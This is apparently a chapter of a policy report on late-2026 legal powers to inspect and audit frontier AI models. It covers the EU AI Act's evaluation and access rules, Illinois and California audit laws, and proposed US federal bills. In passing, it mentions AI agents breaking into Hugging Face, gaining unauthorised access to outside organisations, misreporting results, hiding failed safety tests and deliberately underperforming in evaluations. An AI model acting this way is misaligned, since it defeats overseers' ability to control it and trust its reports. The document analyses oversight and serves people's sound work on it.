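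## The European Commission's power to inspect models, from August 2026

OpenAI decided which outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face breach and which records they could see. On 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in, the European Commission gained powers that do not depend on a company's consent. It can demand information about a general-purpose model and access to the model itself. By early December it had demanded information several times but had not announced any demand for access.

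### From a request to a fine

Four articles of the AI Act set out the steps. The European Commission's online version of the Act includes the changes of July 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

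Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It needs one of two grounds:

- The information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks at EU level, from one of the most capable models.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the second kind of evaluation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert", for example when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can also start this kind of evaluation without an alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

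Under *Article 93*, the Commission may tell a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission may also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the article does not expressly require an evaluation first. A provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

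The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the rules, giving misleading information and refusing access to a model, so a company that refuses access cannot count on a smaller fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

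The European Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for when talks are not enough. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviews with staff. An auditor like Chiodo, who wants access to people above all, would have to rely on the company's cooperation or on the separate powers over AI systems.

### What the Commission can demand to see

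The European Commission set out the detailed procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

To get into a model, the Commission must adopt a decision that names the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and the time limit for providing it. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

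- APIs and internal access;
- source code and model weights;
- the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model.

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the text does not make that a ceiling.

The decision may also set a minimum request rate, which matters for detecting rare faults. For the agent that misreports its results on one simulated night in 500, raising the limit from 60 to 600 requests a minute would cut the chance of missing the fault in a week of testing from 56% to 0.3%.

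Industry groups objected to much of this list when the Commission published a draft in March. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted weights and source code removed from the list. It argued that weights are a prime target for thieves and that secure access on the developer's own machines would be enough. It also wanted the power to "modify" the system's state limited to inspecting it, since Article 92 is a power to evaluate.

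The objection to weights has some force, because a copy held by a regulator could also be stolen. The objection to "modify" is weaker. Apollo Research had to edit o3's reasoning as it worked to find out how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test, and an inspector who could only watch could not have done that. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, supported the broad list. It cited an earlier evaluation of o3 in which METR warned that its methods could not reliably detect a model that underperformed on purpose.

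BSA also pointed out that many models run on cloud computers the developer does not own, so the developer may have no right to give the Commission access to them. The final text still refers to the infrastructure that hosts the model, without distinguishing between owners.

### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission may require the provider to turn off any logging that could record the Commission's activity, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

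The Commission's evaluators might test whether a developer's research agent hides failed safety tests by giving it 500 invented projects, some containing a failure that would embarrass the developer. If the developer could read those requests, it could train the model to pass the next evaluation, or recognise the evaluators' account and serve it a better-behaved version of the model. Uuk welcomed the provision for this reason.

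But the provider then loses its record of what the inspectors did. BSA pointed out that the provider could no longer verify that they had used source code or weights only for the evaluation. CCIA Europe (2026), another technology trade association, added that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to keep them secure, and that security depends on logs. If a copy of the weights appeared on a file-sharing network a month after an inspection, the provider could not tell whether the inspectors had leaked it, and the Commission would struggle to prove that they had not. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log.

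BSA proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on in advance. Agreeing on it could let the company delay the evaluation and learn something about it. A sealed log held by a third party would avoid both problems, and the present text does not rule one out, because the Commission may switch off logging only as far as necessary.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through a public call, which may produce a standing list for later cases, or through the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. CCIA Europe objected to direct appointment because the panel also issues alerts. A panel member who had warned about a model might be reluctant to find it harmless, but few other people may have the skills to evaluate it.

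When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties count against an expert but do not automatically exclude anyone. The METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach worked under an agreement with OpenAI and accepted free use of its models. The Commission would have to weigh both if it considered appointing them to evaluate an OpenAI model before the summer of 2027.

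Uuk wanted stricter rules that would, from the start, bar experts from taking a job with a provider for 12 months after their appointment. From August 2028, the rules would also disqualify experts who had a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months. Uuk proposed the later date because so few qualified people exist now. For comparison, Uuk cited the European Medicines Agency, which checks whether experts worked in the drug industry in the previous three years. The final regulation contains neither ban, so an expert could join a company a month after evaluating its model.

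Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess their security arrangements beforehand and may dismiss experts whose arrangements fail.

### Interim measures and the right to reply

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

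CCIA Europe argued that the Act gives the Commission no such power over models and that an implementing regulation cannot create one. This is plausible, because neither Article 93, which lets the Commission have a model withdrawn, nor the list of punishable conduct in Article 101 mentions interim orders. A provider would probably raise this in court the first time the Commission used the power. CCIA Europe also wanted providers to have a hearing beforehand. The implementing regulation does not expressly provide one, though a recital in the Act (reproduced by Springlex) supports giving model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks.

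Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. CCIA Europe called that page limit too rigid for complex cases, but at the permitted 4,700 characters a page it allows about 39,000 words, and supporting evidence goes in annexes. BSA requested an oral hearing, and the lack of one may matter more in a dispute about how a model works. The provider can see the documents behind the findings with business secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance can read the unredacted file.

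PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and the trade associations described the draft, which differs from the final text in several places.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | A broad list with no explicit test of necessity | Much the same list, but access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
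| Provider's logging | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" |
| Experts' past contracts | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Each expert must make a declaration |
| Objections to an expert | No procedure | The provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Time to reply | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Those words are gone; the text gives examples of suitable reasons |

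The companies gained more time and a way to challenge experts, but the Commission kept nearly all the access it had proposed. A provider's objection may lead to an expert's dismissal only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The Commission did not adopt Uuk's request for published summaries of the results, so the public may never learn what an evaluation found, or even that it took place. The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation, whereas the Code of Practice suggests 20 working days for most outside tests.

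### How far the Commission had gone by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

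On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By mid-October the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

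Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, several civil-society groups urged EU leaders to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They argued that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

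Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. But a spokesperson said the Commission, which had gained the power to inspect models four months earlier, had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

### Models that never leave the company

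The European Commission explains in its published answers on the Act that the rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the EU market. A company that only used its model internally could argue that it is not a provider, though Pistillo offers a contested reading that internal use can count.

OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, so the Commission can ask them for any information it needs to check whether those models comply, which can include information about internal agents. An unreleased agent that could copy a released model's weights is a security risk to that model, and Virkkunen's question about theft by AI covers this risk. The Commission says providers must also tell it once they know that a model in development will be among the most advanced, so it gets some information before release.

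Access under Article 92 is harder to extend because it covers the "model concerned". In the Hugging Face case, as with the duty to report, the Commission has much stronger grounds for seeking access to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the unreleased research model.

Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned this because both incidents occurred during testing, and the Act exempts research. Formal proceedings would let the Commission, and perhaps later the court, settle the question.

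These powers would change little for the laboratory that compared protein recipes A and B, because they apply to the company that provides the model, and because 12 dropped runs are not a systemic risk.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to cooperate with official inspections. Providers must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and give inspectors the technical help they need. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so most internal research agents are not covered.

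South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If the science ministry suspects certain violations, it may demand documents and send officials to a company's premises to examine its records. The ministry can also order the company to correct a violation, but the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would hardly deter a frontier developer.

Britain set up its AI Security Institute without a statutory right to demand access to models, and the institute has tested them by agreement with their developers. Britain's data protection regulator can compel an organisation to admit inspectors, but only to check how it handles personal data.

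## Mandatory audits and licensed auditors in American law, 2026

American lawmakers have mostly turned to private auditors hired by the developers, whereas the European Commission can test a model with its own staff or with experts it appoints. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. Two California laws, signed in September, set rules for AI auditors but do not require any company to hire one. A bill in Congress would require deeper checks than Illinois does and stop states from enforcing their own audit laws.

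### Whom Illinois covers, and from when

Illinois SB 315 is now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, using the same definition as California's SB 53, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. The laboratory that compared protein recipes A and B would have no duties under the Act.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company that crosses the threshold after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The duty to publish a frontier AI framework, the company's written plan for managing catastrophic risks, also starts on 1 January 2028. Auditors should already have frameworks to review by then, because California has required them since January 2026. The Act sets no deadline for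 finishing an audit, so a company could hire its first auditor late in 2028 and publish nothing from the audit until 2029.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which largely repeats SB 53. A large developer must publish its framework and follow it, report on each new model, submit to the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risks or the framework.

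The Act's text gives the audit a narrower scope than Levi and colleagues do, who describe it as covering the Act's obligations generally. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so the Act does not expressly require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. An auditor could check this indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents.

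For most purposes, the company writes the standard that its auditor applies. Suppose a developer's research agents run 200 safety tests on its next model and drop 12 as failed. If the company has promised in its framework that a person will review every excluded result, the auditor can ask for the records of those 12 and report a deviation if nobody reviewed the results. The auditor has little to measure the company against if it has promised only "appropriate" checks on test results. The Act does not require a decision log in either case, but without one, a company that promised to review every excluded result would struggle to prove it had done so.

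The Illinois audit covers agents used inside the company as well as its public products. The company's framework must describe how it decides to use a model extensively in-house and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight. But the audit is limited to catastrophic risk, defined as in SB 53, so it does not cover an agent that spoils an ordinary experiment.

### Access, independence and the audit report

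The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The clause does not mention staff or computer systems. An auditor could argue that any competent audit includes interviews, but the wording would support a company that refused them.

The company may also restrict note taking, copying and the removal of documents, and require the auditor to read them on its premises. These limits make sense for model weights or for a test that involves dangerous biology. If a company applied them to everything, the auditor could read 3,000 transcripts and leave with no record of which ones. Illinois does not require these auditors to keep working papers, which financial auditors must do, and it has no body like the PCAOB to inspect their work.

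The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The Illinois Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a consulting contract might not. Free use of the developer's models, which METR's investigators accepted from OpenAI, might not count either. The Act does not bar auditors from selling other services to the developer, require developers to change auditors after some years, or stop an auditor's staff from taking jobs with the developer.

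Auditors must show competence and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brought in such experts could qualify. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but there is no agreed standard yet for auditing an AI developer.

The finished report must contain:

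- whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the method, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
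- the lead auditor's signature.

The description of methods could be the most useful part. It should show readers if an auditor saw no transcripts from internal agents, unless the company redacts that passage.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Yet the Act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, perhaps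 during an investigation. The company must keep the full report for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward.

Only the attorney general can sue. A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whether it skipped the audit, made a false statement or broke its own framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit at its second level costs about as much as the first fine, so a company would save little by refusing once and would pay more the next year. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

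### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to write the application requirements, the criteria, and procedures for suspending an IVO that breaks them by 1 January 2028. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

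An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding that bear on its independence, but it does not have to report what it found at any company.

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and it gives companies only a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case. The original bill offered a much stronger incentive. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators later proposed a state commission on AI safety standards,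 which was still in the bill when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed it for a hearing on 1 July, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency.

AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as the deadline for a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants licensed in California are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions.

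An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The law as passed bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to work for the developer a few days later.

The two laws may have little to regulate at first, because SB 53 does not require audits. If "state law" in the California statute means only California law, an auditor hired only to check compliance with Illinois law might not need to register in California. Virginia is at an earlier stage. DLA Piper reports that its SB 384 directs officials to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effects it would have.

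### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

The bill classifies companies by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because its revenue floor is much lower than Illinois's, the bill would cover some companies that Illinois's rules do not, such as a start-up that spends billions on AI development but takes in only $100 million a year.

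Every large developer would need a yearly audit, on terms close to those in Illinois. The main improvement is that the auditor could see records and systems and speak to staff, as well as read materials. The drafting is inconsistent about whether officials would see the full report. One clause gives them access to a redacted version, while another requires the company to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post.

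Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate and whether the company follows them. In the example of the 200 safety tests, an IVO could criticise the vague promise of "appropriate" checks and recommend that the company keep decision logs, which the bill itself does not require.

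The assessment would work in steps:

1. The IVO asks for information, and the company must provide timely access. The IVO must disclose any material limit on what it could see.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes before the government sees it.
3. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
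4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government its own account, including the IVO's opinion.

If the IVO later learns that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, it must submit a new report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's training, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

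Two of the bill's provisions address weaknesses in ordinary audits. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements, but the bill does not require that any fixed share of the work be rechecked. The company and the IVO would also have to keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years. Those materials would probably include any agent transcripts the IVO relied on, but the company could delete the rest.

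The standard of adequacy is the weakest part of the bill. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects its model to produce benefits worth $50 billion, and the IVO puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes by this simple calculation. Few engineers would accept a 1% chance of disaster in an aircraft or a reactor. Nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well, so an IVO could justify almost any conclusion by adjusting its estimates.

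The FRONTIER Act would also require companies to report unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The three state laws do not require a report of loss of control when nobody was hurt. Under the bill, a report would be due within 72 hours of the company having reason to believe an incident occurred. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that had counted as loss of control, its report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents began to break into Hugging Face. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI might have answered that it did not yet know its own agents were responsible.

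Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had earlier released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper reports that it too would have the government license IVOs to audit large developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the bill as of December 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

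Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, when California's legislature opened its new session on 7 December 2026. She chairs the committee that had pressed for audits in SB 53. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), large developers, those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, would have to accept "state-assigned embedded evaluators".

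If the state assigns the evaluators, a company could not shop for a lenient one. The evaluators would be there by law, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, while Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies depends on an invitation. The summary omits a good deal, including who would pay the evaluators, what they could read and whether they could publish their findings. The Gujarat experiment changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them, so a scheme that changed only who chose them might achieve less.

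AB 1 would also require developers to assess catastrophic risk before using a frontier model internally and to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in immediate danger. Bauer-Kahan's office says the wider definition of an incident would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Newsweek reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

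A companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, deals more directly with AI that does AI research. Developers would publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and an independent party would verify them. The Office of Emergency Services could delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. Computing use is easier to check than the quality of an agent's decisions, because chips and power consumption leave records outside the agent's control. The figures would show how much research the agents were doing but not whether they reported it honestly.

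Both bills are at an early stage, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement in less than two months. Thomas Woodside, whose Secure AI Project sponsors both, thinks there may be little time to get them right. He wrote on X that full recursive self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027, a year before the first compulsory audits start in Illinois.

### The texts compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO | ASSURE Act (summary) |
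|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; criteria due by 2028, registry by 2029 | Bill | Bill | Bill |
| Who pays | Developer | Whoever orders an audit | Developer | Developer hires the IVO; regulations would add funding rules | Not specified |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with section 10, mainly the company's own framework | Depends on the contract | Compliance with the company's own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Not specified |
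| Access to logs | Materials "reasonably necessary"; no duty to keep agent logs | No right of access | Necessary records, systems and staff; no duty to keep agent logs | The same, unredacted; supporting materials kept for five years | Not specified |
| Internal use | Included, for catastrophic risk | No specific rule | Included as far as the framework covers it | Expressly included | Risk assessment before use |
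| Publication | Summary and redacted report | IVOs' methods and funding go to the state, but no audit findings | Summary and redacted report | The same; officials can see the full version | Not specified |
| Maximum fine for a developer | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None for declining an audit | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | Not specified |

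Because fines under the federal bill accrue daily, a company that ignored its framework for 30 days would risk up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### Who would do the audits, and at what cost

Fear of a shortage of auditors shaped several of these texts. The 2025 draft of SB 53 would have delayed mandatory audits until 2030 for this reason. The FRONTIER Act would start IVO assessments only after the Under Secretary has licensed an organisation with capacity to take a client. It would also have Congress's auditors report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. The bill requires an IVO to understand frontier models and be independent of the AI industry, a rare combination because most people with that understanding have worked in the industry.

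The shortage looks manageable for the Illinois audits, because so few companies must be audited. If ten companies each needed six people for six months, the work would take 30 person-years annually. Firms can contract with specialists, and the federal bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of its work. More people should also enter the business once yearly demand is guaranteed, since they have little reason to while audits are voluntary. Continuous assessment would need many more people, as would embedded evaluation if evaluators had to follow thousands of research agents.

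Cost is a weaker objection. A $1 million audit would cost a company at Illinois's threshold 0.2% of its revenue. A company that only just counts as large under the federal bill might have revenue of $17 million a year, and the same audit would cost it 6% of that. But it would also be spending about $333 million a year on AI development, and the audit would add only 0.3% to that spending. Duplication would be a fairer complaint if several states required audits on different terms. Illinois partly addresses this by letting companies comply through a federal law instead, if the state finds that law, including its audit requirements, at least substantially equivalent to its own.

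### What a clean report would prove

In Illinois, a favourable audit would mean that a company had substantially done what it said it would do. Such an audit could mislead the public if readers took it to mean that a model is safe. A company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short. Some companies might respond by removing specific commitments from their frameworks, especially since breaking one can bring a fine.

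Publication limits that tactic, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Customers and journalists can then compare the old and new versions. California guards against the same misunderstanding by requiring its agency to state prominently that the published criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. The legislature also dropped the presumption of reasonable care, so an audit does not give a company legal protection.

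The federal bill tries to fix the problem by having IVOs judge adequacy, but they must also be willing to criticise. It would give them near-total immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations could afford to assess a system that might cause a billion dollars of damage. But the immunity would also remove one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful.

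The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the company did not carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems. It may also encourage long reports that list every conceivable weakness, so that the IVO can later show it mentioned the one that mattered.

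### How much the public should see

Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of an audit, as they do with the internal-use summaries that SB 53 keeps confidential. But the company makes the first decision about what to remove, and it also has an incentive to remove passages that are merely unfavourable. In Illinois, officials who suspect excessive redaction may have only the same redacted version as the public.

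The federal bill has a better procedure for IVO reports. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days and may read the full text. But the bill also lets companies redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". The assessment is mainly about those mechanisms, so a company could try to remove most of the substance. Amodei's proposal would bar companies from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, a plainer rule that would work in either law.

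### State laws against a federal one

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the federal government's stance to concern that too much regulation will discourage AI development. Levi and colleagues call the result a "patchwork" of state laws, while DLA Piper finds the same three statutes so similar that they amount to an emerging national standard. DLA Piper's description fits the texts better for now, since the definitions are nearly identical and the audit is the one large difference, but it would fit less well if California passed AB 1 and SB 27.

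Supporters of state laws reply that there is no federal law to wait for. The Daily Herald quotes Pritzker saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but have been unwilling. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, made the same complaint in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. That would probably end the Illinois audits and the main duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although a state might argue that an older law imposes no new obligations. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports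 and sue companies that break the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act sets no end date for its limits on state laws, while the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, Newsweek reports.

The federal bill would bar state laws before the federal duties replacing them began. If Congress passed the same text on 1 March 2027, the bar would apply at once, because the bill does not postpone it. The government would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and companies would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors. IVO assessments would come later still, up to a year after the first suitable licence. For some months no company would have to report an incident to either level of government, and the Illinois audits due from January 2028 might never begin. Congress could close the gap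 by adding one sentence to keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.
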